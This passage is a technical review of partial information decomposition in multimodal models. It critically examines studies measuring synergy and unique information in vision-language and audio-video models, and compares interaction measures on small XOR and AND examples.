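Synergy in the labels measures the information a perfect model would have to get by combining its inputs, but a trained model may learn something else. For example, a linear classifier trained on XOR can get at most three of the four input combinations right, which it can do by computing OR and being wrong only when both inputs are 1. The labels contain 1 bit of synergy, while the model's predictions contain only 0.5 bits, along with 0.31 bits of redundancy. The predictions contain this synergy even though the model uses no interaction between its inputs.

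Conversely, a model can combine its inputs in a way that the labels don't require, as in the earlier experiment with random labels, where interactions made up more than half of a network's output. Measuring synergy in predictions doesn't reveal this, because the decomposition doesn't compare the predictions with the correct answers.

Liang and colleagues' study of mood in adolescents shows how misleading this can be. Their models used the words people typed on their phones and the timing of their keystrokes to predict negative, neutral or positive mood. CVX estimated 0.40 bits of synergy in the labels:

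| Design | Synergy in predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Products of matching features only | 0.41 bits | 27% |
| Learned multiplicative weights | 0.40 bits | 36% |
| Tensor fusion | 0.32 bits | 57% |
| Training to reconstruct the inputs as well | 0.18 bits | 52% |
| Early fusion | 0.08 bits | 51% |

The two models whose synergy was closest to that of the labels were less accurate than always answering "positive". That would score about 44% if the test data have the same mix of moods as the full dataset. The data come from only 17 people, so the exact accuracies are uncertain.

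On the sarcasm dataset MUSTARD, the additive model's predictions contained more synergy between audio and text than tensor fusion's (0.33 bits against 0.25). The additive model was also more accurate (70% against 59%), even though MUSTARD has the largest share of synergy among the six datasets in the first table. Liang and colleagues write that higher-order interactions help on this dataset, but these results don't support that. The comparison is less certain because MUSTARD has only 690 clips.

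Predictions also tend to have more total information than labels. If a model has no randomness, its inputs fully determine its predictions, whether right or wrong. Noise and disagreement between annotators leave some uncertainty in the labels that the inputs can't remove.

The decomposition helps explain what happens when a modality is missing. Across Liang and colleagues' models, the loss of accuracy correlated with the missing input's unique information (0.8). Some models lost accuracy even though that input had almost no unique information (0.05 bits or less). In these cases, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). These results fit the definitions, since removing an input removes both its unique information and the synergy.

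### Training for each type of interaction

Could a model do better if its training treated redundant, unique and synergistic information separately? Yang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with DMIL, their model with a component for each part. They compared it with joint training of one network on both inputs, an ensemble that combines the predictions of separately trained single-input models, and eleven other methods:

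| Dataset | Joint training | Ensemble | Best other method | DMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotion, audio and video) | 72.6% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Kinetic-Sounds (actions, audio and video) | 85.1% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Kinetic-Sounds with transformers | 67.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| UCF101 (actions, images and motion) | 79.3% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| MOSEI (sentiment, video and text) | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 81.1% |

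DMIL has the highest accuracy throughout. It exceeds joint training by 1.7 to 6.4 points and the best alternative by 0.3 to 2.4 points, though the two smallest of these latter gains are within the spread between runs.

The ensemble beats joint training in four of the five comparisons. If the ensemble adds up its models' scores, it is additive, and joint training therefore lost more accuracy in those four cases than it gained from any interactions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competition between the inputs during joint training. Like the ensemble, DMIL trains parts of each input to predict the label directly, which may account for much of DMIL's advantage over joint training.

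On question answering, joint training scored higher than the ensemble but lower than DMIL. The scores on VQA 2.0 were 67.7% for joint training, 58.0% for the ensemble and 70.1% for DMIL, and on CLEVR they were 62.7%, 58.4% and 63.1%. Yang and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly when both single-input models were wrong. These made up 11.4% of VQA 2.0 questions and 9.7% of CLEVR questions for DMIL, and 9.5% and 7.5% for joint training.

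They call this share "synergy", but an additive model can have it too. In the apple-counting task, two single-input models that guess independently are wrong at the same time in about a quarter of cases, while the additive model is always right, so its share would be about 25%. A higher share also doesn't mean that accuracy rises by as much. On CLEVR, DMIL gained 2.2 points over joint training on these questions but only 0.4 points overall, so it did worse on questions that at least one single-input model could answer.

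To test whether the separation helps, Yang and colleagues removed each of its two steps in turn, and separately replaced its specialised layers with ordinary ones. Each change lowered accuracy on CREMA-D and Kinetic-Sounds. The steps therefore contribute to accuracy, but these results don't show that each component contains only the type of information it is named after.

### When examples with missing inputs are left out

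All these comparisons use examples that have both inputs. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can bias estimates of what an input adds. In breast cancer screening, for instance, doctors order a biopsy only after an abnormal mammogram, so a dataset of patients who had both tests differs from the population that had mammograms.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AND of two fair bits, the rule for the skunk memes. They made the second bit and the label missing in half of 10,000 examples, with a probability that depended on the first bit. The first bit was then 1 in 80% of the complete examples. (The formula in the paper would make it 20%, but only 80% reproduces its results for AND.) With the first bit usually 1, the label usually equals the second bit, so the second bit seems to provide a lot of information by itself:

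| Data | Redundancy | Unique to first bit | Unique to second bit | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, exact | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Complete examples, exact | 0.17 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Complete examples, estimated | 0.15 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Complete examples, estimated with weights | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The paper lists the estimated 0.44 bits under the first bit, but its accuracy measure and the exact calculation both show that they belong under the second.

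The correction weights each complete example by one divided by its probability of being complete. Here that probability is 80% when the first bit is 1 and 20% when it is 0, so the weights are 1.25 and 5, and both values of the bit count equally again. Choi and colleagues apply these weights when training and evaluating the models. They aim to estimate what an input would add if it were available for everyone, not to make predictions more accurate.

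The method requires that whether an input is missing depends only on what the researchers recorded. Choi and colleagues give the example of a car's laser sensor that fails in extreme weather. The weights can correct for the missing data if the camera shows the weather, but not if the failures depend on a temperature that nobody recorded.

Weighting also works only if every kind of example has some chance of being complete. If no patient with a normal mammogram ever has a biopsy, no weighting can show what a biopsy would add for them. For the same reason, weighting could not make up for the tweets with opposite sentiments that are apparently missing from T-ST2.

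## Information decomposition of large vision-language models

A large vision-language model is a language model that receives pictures through a vision encoder, which turns each picture into a sequence of embeddings like those of the words. Such models know a great deal from text before they see any picture, so a correct answer may owe little to the image. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to the answers of 26 of these models, from 11 families with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks:

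- MMBench has general questions about pictures, with two to four options.
- POPE asks whether a certain object is in the picture, with the options yes and no.
- Reefknot asks how two objects in the picture relate to each other, with four options.
- PMC-VQA asks about medical images, with four options.

### How to get an answer from one input

The BATCH estimator needs predictions from the text alone and from the image alone, but these models normally receive both. Xiu and colleagues worked around this as follows:

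1. Run the model on the image and the question, and record the probability of each option.
2. Replace the image embeddings with random noise that has the same mean and spread in every dimension, and run the model again. This gives the text-only prediction.
3. Put the image back and replace all the text embeddings with noise in the same way. This gives the image-only prediction.
4. Rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. If their total was below 0.3 before rescaling, treat all options as equally likely instead.
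5. Average the image embeddings of each example, and separately its text embeddings. Pass these averages and the three predictions to BATCH.

The fourth step matters when a model is more likely to write something other than one of the options, because rescaling alone could turn a tiny preference for option B into a confident answer. No step uses the correct answers, so the results describe the model's predictions, whether or not they are right.

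All 26 models have open weights. The procedure changes embeddings inside the model, which companies generally don't let outsiders do with proprietary models. The results therefore can't show how the strongest proprietary models use images.

### Synergy and accuracy

Redundancy and vision-unique information were small throughout, so Xiu and colleagues concentrated on synergy and language-unique information. Synergy had a much larger share on MMBench and POPE, which they call synergy-driven, than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, which they call knowledge-driven. They then ranked the 26 models by each quantity and calculated rank correlations:

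| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Total information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.632 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.157 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.266 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.559 | 0.400 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy tend to be more accurate and to lose more accuracy without the image. Both relationships are weaker on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, and the correlation of 0.357 on Reefknot could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Xiu and colleagues conclude that language-unique information becomes more predictive of accuracy on knowledge-driven tasks. Its correlation with accuracy is higher on Reefknot and PMC-VQA than on MMBench and POPE, but still slightly below that of synergy. On PMC-VQA, total information predicts accuracy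 better than either synergy or language-unique information.

Part of the correlation may come from differences in how well models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its first token was the right letter, so a model that writes full sentences can score 0%. They name two older models, InstructBLIP and Fuyu, that tend to write full sentences. Such a model probably also assigns little probability to the answer letters, in which case the fourth step makes its output uniform and its synergy zero. If two of the 26 models ranked last in both accuracy and synergy and the other 24 showed no relationship, the correlation would still be about 0.2.

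That is too little to explain the correlation of 0.75, and the correlation also appears without those two models. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* repeats the analysis on 20 newer models and reports correlations between synergy and accuracy of at least 0.718 on MMBench, POPE and MMStar. MMStar is designed to exclude questions that models can answer without the picture. The correlation calculated from the published MMBench values is 0.68, which is slightly lower than reported but still clear.

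### Fusion-centred and language-centred families

Xiu and colleagues found relatively high synergy in the Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 families, which they call fusion-centric. Gemma3 and Cambrian-1, which they call language-centric, have more language-unique information. All families have less synergy on the knowledge-driven benchmarks, but their relative positions stay similar.

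The repeat analysis gives values for individual models, in bits:

| Model | MMBench: synergy | MMBench: language-unique | MMBench: accuracy | PMC-VQA: synergy | PMC-VQA: language-unique | PMC-VQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.10 | 0.63 | 85.4% | 0.32 | 0.65 | 53.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 88.0% | 0.25 | 0.55 | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 91.3% | 0.28 | 0.85 | 56.8% |
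| Cambrian-1 8B | 0.05 | 1.47 | 71.6% | 0.06 | 0.55 | 39.6% |
| Gemma3 27B | 0.15 | 1.78 | 84.1% | 0.02 | 2.00 | 53.4% |

On both benchmarks, Gemma3 27B has far less synergy than Qwen2.5-VL 7B but is almost as accurate, so a model can apparently do well without much synergy. The two studies' estimates differ by at most 0.015 bits for the four models whose values both publish. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the studies used the same estimator and nearly the same procedure, so any flaw in the procedure would affect both.

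Models in the same family can differ as much as models from different families. Cambrian-1's synergy on MMBench rises from 0.05 bits at 8 billion parameters to 0.62 at 34 billion. On POPE, the middle-sized Gemma3 has slightly more synergy than language-unique information (0.53 bits against 0.49), while the smallest and largest have mostly language-unique information.

Xiu and colleagues also looked at how the shares change with size on the two synergy-driven benchmarks. All changes are in percentage points:

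| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Synergy share | Language-unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 to 7 | +11.9 | +11.9 | −6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 to 72 | +3.1 | +14.8 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 to 7 | +5.7 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 to 72 | −3.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 to 7 | +1.3 | −6.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 to 72 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2 to 8 | +7.3 | +36.8 | −55.6 |
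| InternVL2.5 | 8 to 78 | +3.6 | +10.6 | +3.8 |
| InternVL3 | 2 to 8 | +2.7 | +2.5 | −6.2 |
| InternVL3 | 8 to 78 | +6.4 | +4.6 | −10.3 |

They conclude that larger models improve more through fusion than through stronger language priors. Across the ten steps, the change in accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in synergy's share and −0.42 with the change in the language-unique share, which supports this conclusion. But ten steps from five families are not much evidence, and Qwen2-VL gained 5.7 points of accuracy with hardly any change in synergy.

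The table also casts doubt on whether each family has a fixed strategy. InternVL2.5's language-unique share falls by 55.6 points from the smallest model to the next size up, so the smallest model's share must be at least 55.6%. By this measure, that model relied mainly on language, although its family is classed as fusion-centric.

### Why multiple choice produces synergy

Multiple-choice questions can produce synergy even when the picture alone shows the answer. Suppose pictures show a cat or a dog equally often, and the question is always "Which animal is this?" If the label is the word "cat" or "dog", the image provides the whole bit of information by itself, so there is no synergy.

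Now let the label be a letter. Half of the questions list the cat as A and the dog as B, and the other half swap them. The image alone no longer gives any information about the label, since a dog can be A or B. The text alone doesn't either. Together they determine the letter, so the entire bit is now synergy, although the pictures and the question are the same as before.

The letters follow the XOR pattern, so choosing the right one requires a non-additive interaction. But this interaction may consist only of finding the letter next to the word "dog". POPE's yes-or-no questions have a similar structure, because the correct answer for a picture of a dog is "yes" if the question is about a dog and "no" if it is about a cat.

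The measurements fit this explanation. On one Reefknot question that Xiu and colleagues show in detail, all four models tested gave every option a probability of 25% when given the image without the text. In the repeat analysis, vision-unique information was below 0.03 bits for every model on every benchmark.

If the image alone gives no information about the answer, I(V;Y) is zero. Redundancy and vision-unique information add up to I(V;Y) and can't be negative, so both are zero too. The consistency equations then leave

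U_T = I(T;Y)

S = I(V;Y|T)

Language-unique information is therefore whatever the text provides, and synergy is whatever the image adds once the text is known. Two ordinary measurements, one with the image and one without, would give the same result as the full decomposition.

This makes the correlation between synergy and the effect of removing the image less surprising. Both compare a model's answers with and without the image, one in bits and the other in accuracy. The correlation isn't guaranteed, because an image can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. It also doesn't come only from the difference between the two kinds of model family, since in the repeat analysis it is 0.86 on MMBench across all 20 models and 0.70 without Gemma3 and Cambrian-1. But the correlation is weak evidence that synergy measures something beyond reliance on the image.

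To test robustness, Xiu and colleagues tried three ways of summarising the embeddings and three thresholds for the fourth step on four models. On PMC-VQA, language-unique information stayed the same to three decimals in every case. On MMBench, the largest change in synergy was from 0.630 to 0.606 bits. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. However, the embeddings affect only the search over pairings, and when the image alone provides no information, that search always gives I(T;Y). The checks also did not vary choices that could matter more, such as replacing an input with noise or using letters as answers.

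### When confidence counts as information

Replacing the image with noise creates another problem, which is visible in the formula that the repeat analysis gives for the information in one example's text:

i(t) = Σ_y p(y|t) log₂ [p(y|t) / p(y)]

Here p(y|t) is the model's output when noise replaces the image, and p(y) is its average output over the dataset with both inputs present. The formula for the information from both inputs is the same, with p(y|t,v) in place of p(y|t). Each formula measures how far a prediction is from the average one, but neither measures whether the two runs give the same answer.

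Suppose a question has four options, which the model chooses equally often across the dataset, and compare two models:

| | Without the image | With the image | Language-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% for each state | Certain of Massachusetts | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Second model | Certain of Vermont | Certain of Massachusetts | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The image decides the answer in both models, but the second gets no synergy because it was already confident without the image.

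Xiu and colleagues found a case like this on MMBench, where Gemma3 had to identify Massachusetts on a map. Without the image, it strongly favoured Vermont. With the image, it answered correctly, but the decomposition gave high language-unique information and no synergy. Xiu and colleagues suggest that the image can override a wrong guess without fusing with the text. A simpler explanation is that the method counts confidence in Vermont as information about a final answer of Massachusetts. This could not happen if p(y|t) were the average of the model's real answers to that text over different images, as the theory requires. The method instead takes p(y|t) from the noise run, which need not match that average.

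Gemma3's language-centred profile may arise because it ignores images or because it is overconfident when it receives noise in place of one. The label "knowledge-driven" is similarly ambiguous. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3 4B has 1.86 bits of language-unique information, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options, but its accuracy is only 43.4%. It evidently makes confident predictions from the text alone and is often wrong. Low synergy on medical questions could also mean that the models can't interpret the images and rely on the text instead.

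Accuracy without the image could help decide between these explanations. The repeat analysis reports that Gemma3 27B's accuracy on MMBench falls only from 84.1% to 83.2% when the image is removed, which suggests the model does ignore the images. But some of the study's text-only accuracies are hard to believe. They reach 84.2% on POPE, where guessing gives 50% and the question gives no clue to what is in the picture. On MMStar, which was meant to exclude questions answerable from text, they range from 36.5% to 55.8%.

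The POPE decompositions are also impossible as printed. For 16 of the 20 models, the four parts add up to more than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no answer allows. The largest total is 1.38 bits, for Gemma3 12B.

POPE is the only benchmark with noticeable redundancy, between 0.18 and 0.42 bits. Xiu and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that the picture and the object's name can each confirm that the object is present, but the picture alone doesn't show which object the question is about. The redundancy could instead come from a default answer. If a model answered "no" with 95% probability whenever noise replaced the question, and its normal answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", the formula would give 0.71 bits of image information, even though the answer wouldn't depend on the picture.

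Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their single-input predictions are approximations, that their correlations don't establish causes, and that their method can't cover open-ended text because it needs a fixed list of answers. As with any PID result, showing a non-additive interaction would take a further test, such as the EMAP projection that lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA 2.0.

### Keeping the question in place

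Keeping the question in every run is one way to reduce the effect of the question format. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* does this with models that take video, audio and text. Its main analysis decomposes I(V,A;Y|T), the information that video V and audio A add once the text T is known. The researchers replaced the video or the audio with noise.

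They tested three models on questions about music videos. One set of 1,800 questions was meant to require both sight and sound, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch:

| Model | Video-unique | Audio-unique | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.22 bits | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 bits | 0.55 bits | 0.21 bits | 52.0% | 50.0% |
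| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.32 bits | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Redundancy was close to zero, and synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the total. The researchers call this a sensory synergy bottleneck. Shuffling the videos lowered accuracy more than shuffling the sound.

Here vision has a lot of unique information, whereas in the image experiments it had almost none. We would expect this from the format argument, since a model that still has the question can use the video alone to choose an option. The comparison is indirect because the models, tasks and second input all differ. A more direct test would ask the same question about every image, with the same options in the same order, so that the image alone could be enough to choose the right letter.

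These amounts can't be exactly right either. The study's templates offer at most four options, which limits the total to 2 bits, but all three models exceed that. Although audio has more than half a bit of unique information, removing it lowers accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points on questions that supposedly require sound. Either many of these questions don't require it, or the models make poor use of the audio.

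### Where synergy appears in the network

Xiu and colleagues also looked for the layer where synergy arises. They used the logit lens, which passes each layer's hidden state directly through the model's output layer to get an answer from that layer. They then decomposed these answers on MMBench and PMC-VQA.

Early layers had almost no information of any kind. Synergy and language-unique information appeared in the middle to late layers. Language-unique information kept growing until the second-to-last layer, then fell sharply in the last layer, while synergy jumped. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as a late fusion of image and text. They planned to study six models, but the logit lens gave no meaningful answers for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. Of the other four, InternVL3 2B lacked the final drop in language-unique information. The repeat analysis found a similar final jump in LLaVA-1.5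 on MMStar and a weaker one on the college-level questions in MMMU.

Some of this pattern may come from the lens. The output layer was trained to decode only the last hidden state, so it may fail to decode information that earlier layers hold in another form. If it gives the option letters little probability, the fourth step of the procedure replaces the answer with a uniform distribution, which contains no information. A sudden rise may therefore mark the layer where the answer can first be decoded as a letter, which can come after image and text have combined.

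Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, measured the hidden states directly instead of using the lens. They ran LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaVA-1.6 7B on six types of GQA question, with at least 900 correctly answered questions per type. At each of the 32 layers, they averaged the hidden states at the image positions and, separately, at the question positions. They then decomposed the information that these two averages provide about the model's score for the correct answer.

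Vision-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models translate the picture into the language part of the network instead of fusing the two. They say in their abstract that synergy stays below 2%, but their results for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 range from 2.5% to 11% depending on the question type. That is still far less than Xiu and colleagues found on MMBench.

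The two results are compatible because the studies define "language" differently. Xiu and colleagues define it as the text without any picture, while Wu and colleagues define it as whatever the question positions contain, which can include a lot of information about the picture after several layers of attention. If a question position has combined the word "left" with the location of a cat, the combination counts as language-unique in Wu and colleagues' study and as synergy in Xiu and colleagues' study.

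To test whether the picture reaches the answer this way, Wu and colleagues blocked all attention from the question positions to the image in LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and total information would all rise. For questions about spatial relations, they did:

| | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.72 bits | 21.48 bits | 0.85 bits | 23.20 bits |
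| Attention blocked | 0.85 bits | 23.14 bits | 1.07 bits | 25.20 bits |

All three predictions held for only two of the six question types. More importantly, language-unique information hardly fell anywhere, with changes ranging from −3.3% to +9.5%. If most of it had been visual information arriving through the blocked connections, it should have dropped sharply. One possible reason it didn't is that blocking attention also changes the score being predicted, so the hidden states at the question positions may predict the altered score just as well. The experiment shows that the connections affect the measurements, but it doesn't confirm that visual information turns into language information.

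The amounts themselves are implausible. LLaVA-1.5 averages a total of 22 bits, twice what it takes to pick one of GQA's roughly 1,800 answers. For a continuous score, the paper's formula, I = −½ log(1 − ρ²), would give 22 bits only if ρ² were within one part in ten trillion of 1. Wu and colleagues also define redundancy as the smaller of the two single-input amounts, so at least one unique part must be zero, but both are above zero for LLaVA-1.5 on five of the six question types. Applying the formula to many dimensions separately and adding the results could explain both problems, since it would count shared information repeatedly. Wu and colleagues advise caution with the absolute values and put more trust in the trends, which are very similar in the two models.

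Kim and colleagues used GeoPID, which also analyzes hidden layers, to compare 22 models on 14 benchmarks. They found that the directions shared by image and text generally increase in the early layers. Models differ most at about 80% to 95% of the network's depth. There, Vision-R1 7B, ViGoRL 7B and OpenVLThinker 7B have stronger text-unique and weaker vision-unique directions than InternVL3 8B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The latter three models also tend to have more synergy and more vision-unique information about the answer.

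GeoPID finds a non-negligible amount of vision-unique information. The amount is highest for questions that depend on visual detail, and on those questions it is higher when the model answers correctly. This doesn't contradict the near-zero values that Xiu and colleagues report, because GeoPID measures the information at the last input position, where the model has already processed the question.

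The studies agree that important changes happen late in the network, but not that these changes are synergy. Synergy jumps clearly in the last layer only in the two studies that used both BATCH and the logit lens. In the video and audio models, synergy also rises late, after video-unique information, but stays smaller.

### Synergy during instruction tuning

To find out when models learn to combine image and text, Xiu and colleagues retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the original data. The first of the two training stages trains only the small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using examples of instructions about pictures. They saved four checkpoints of each model per stage and decomposed the checkpoints' answers on MMBench and PMC-VQA.

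Synergy and language-unique information stayed low during the first stage and rose clearly during the second. Synergy increased more than language-unique information in the 7B model, but less in the 13B model. Xiu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is the stage when the model learns fusion.

However, instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in the requested form. Before instruction tuning, LLaVA-1.5 may give the option letters too little probability to pass the threshold, which would make every part of the decomposition zero regardless of what the model can do. The low language-unique information in the first stage suggests this, because the language model doesn't change during that stage and still has the knowledge from its earlier training, yet almost none of it appears in the measurements. Counting the answers that fell below the threshold at each checkpoint would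 help distinguish learning to combine image and text from learning to answer with a letter.

The difference between the two sizes is also uncertain because it comes from one training run per size. It does not fit the pattern in the scaling table, where larger models usually gained more synergy than language-unique information.

### Training on examples chosen by their decomposition

If low synergy holds a model back, training that raises it should improve accuracy. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* tests this by giving some training examples more weight than others. The researchers decomposed the answers of Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 3,000 MMBench training questions and scored each question by

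(1 − synergy share) × (1 − language-unique share) × fusion potential

Fusion potential is how much less uncertain the model is with both inputs than with the better single input. They first picked the 746 questions with the highest language-unique share and halved their weight. From the rest, they took the 389 with the highest scores and tripled theirs. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights in the last fifth of the layers, and did the same with other ways of choosing the questions:

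| Weights of training questions | MMBench | MMStar | POPE | MMMU | PMC-VQA | Synergy on MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.3% | 60.7% | 86.4% | 54.1% | 53.1% | 1.15 bits |
| All equal | 89.1% | 62.0% | 87.2% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 1.20 bits |
| Random | 88.8% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 53.2% | 1.16 bits |
| By difficulty | 89.4% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 54.3% | 53.4% | 1.22 bits |
| By how much the image reduces uncertainty | 89.6% | 63.0% | 87.8% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 1.24 bits |
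| By the PID scores | 90.2% | 64.3% | 88.5% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 1.36 bits |

Weighting by PID scores worked best on the three benchmarks with high synergy and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two. The most useful comparison is with the method in the row above, which uses the reduction in uncertainty. When the image-only prediction is uninformative, the text is the better single input and fusion potential equals that reduction, so the difference between the two rows shows roughly what the decomposition adds. On MMStar, the difference is 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4).

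The researchers wanted the score to select questions where the model could fuse image and text but doesn't yet, but it tends to favour questions where the text already makes the model fairly confident and the image adds about as much again. When redundancy and vision-unique information are close to zero, the synergy share and the language-unique share add up to about 1. The score's first two factors then multiply to roughly synergy share × language-unique share, which is largest when the two shares are equal. The questions it favours may still be good training examples for reasons unrelated to unused fusion.

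Results for two other models were mixed. With PID weights, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 0.8 points higher on MMBench and 1.5 higher on MMStar than with equal weights. Gemma3 12B scored 0.2 points higher on MMBench but 1.9 lower on MMStar, and its synergy barely changed. On MMMU, Gemma3 scored 59.3% with equal weights and 54.1% with PID weights. The original model had scored 54.6%, so most of that gap comes from an unexplained gain with equal weights. The researchers suggest that reweighting can strengthen a model's use of both inputs but may not create it.

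These experiments go further than comparing existing models, since the researchers changed the training and both synergy and accuracy rose. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the extra synergy caused the extra accuracy. Training that helps a model get more from pictures would raise both.

Kim and colleagues used GeoPID to change how models process images without any training. While a model runs, the method strengthens the part of the image representation that lies along the vision-unique directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 64.6%. This is direct evidence that the models had been underusing some visual information. The method finds the directions from the image and text representations alone, without calculating how much the directions reveal about the answer, so the result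 does not test GeoPID's information measures. Attributing the gain to the vision-unique directions in particular also requires comparing it with the gain from strengthening other image directions by the same amount.

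## Where the measures agree and disagree on the same examples

Most studies so far have applied one measure to one set of models, so two results could differ because of the models or because of the measures. Separating these explanations requires applying several measures to the same case. If the inputs are one text bit and one image bit, each measure can be computed in a few lines of arithmetic.

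### Four small cases

In the first three cases below, the text bit and the image bit are fair and independent. The label is their XOR, their AND, or a copy of the text bit, and the model computes that function. In the fourth case, the text and image bits are always equal, and the label is their shared value. The model computes AND, which always gives the correct label because the AND of two equal bits is that bit.

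All four models output 0 or 1. EMAP uses this output with a cut-off of 0.5. InterSHAP uses the probability of the predicted answer and replaces a missing bit by averaging over the dataset. Hu and colleagues' cooperation score replaces a single missing bit with 0 and uses the most common answer when both are missing.

| Measure | XOR | AND | Copy of the text | Always agree, model computes AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
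| Interaction's share of output variance, all pairings | 0.25/0.25 = 100% | 0.0625/0.1875 = 33% | 0/0.25 = 0% | 0.0625/0.1875 = 33% |
| Accuracy lost under EMAP | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Accuracy lost when text is shuffled | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 75 = 25 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| Accuracy lost when image is shuffled | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 75 = 25 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 75 = 25 |
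| InterSHAP | 0.5/0.5 = 100% | 0.125/0.375 = 33% | 0/0.5 = 0% | 0/0.5 = 0% |
| Cooperation score | 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50 | 100 − 75 − 75 + 75 = 25 | 100 − 100 − 50 + 50 = 0 | 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50 |
| Redundancy | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unique to the text | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Synergy | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For XOR, every row and column of scores averages 0.5, so the projected score is 0.5 for every pair and the projected model performs at chance. For AND, the row and column averages are 0 and 0.5 and the overall average is 0.25, which gives projected scores of −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Only the last is above the cut-off, so all four answers stay correct.

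The measures agree that XOR is all interaction and that copying the text involves none. They disagree about AND, and even more about the fourth case, where the cooperation score is as high as for XOR but synergy and InterSHAP are zero.

InterSHAP equals the variance share in the first three columns. The two are always equal when a model outputs only 0 or 1 and the test set contains every pairing equally often, because each average effect on the predicted answer is then twice the variance of that effect. In the fourth column, only two of the four pairings occur. The interaction is −0.25 for one and +0.25 for the other, so it averages to zero, although it makes up a third of the effects for each pairing.

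### Three meanings of "uses interaction"

AND shows that the statement "this model uses interaction" can mean at least three things:

- The model's output is not a sum of a text part and an image part. This is true of AND with outputs of 0 and 1, where interaction makes up a third of the variance.
- The non-additive part makes the model more accurate. This is false for the same model, since EMAP costs it nothing.
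- Text and image together provide information about the answer that neither provides alone. This is true, since synergy is 0.5 bits.

A model that scores each pair as t + v − 1.5 and answers "yes" above zero gives the same four answers as the previous model, but its score is additive, so interaction's share of the variance falls from 33% to zero. Shuffling and PID use only the model's answers, so they give the same values as before, as would any other measure based on answers alone.

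A model that loses accuracy under EMAP must have non-additive scores, but a model can have non-additive scores without losing accuracy, as the AND example shows. Synergy doesn't guarantee either result. The model that adds points has synergy, yet its scores are additive and it loses no accuracy under EMAP.

### What replaces a missing input

Except for PID on discrete data, all these measures have to estimate what a model would do without one of its inputs. They do this in different ways. Suppose the model computes AND, the text bit is 1, and the image is missing:

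| Replacement for the image | Output if the bits are independent | Output if the bits always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the outputs over all images | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image from a random example | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | Depends on how the model reacts | Depends on how the model reacts |
| Separate text classifier, trained on the labels | 0.5 | 1 |

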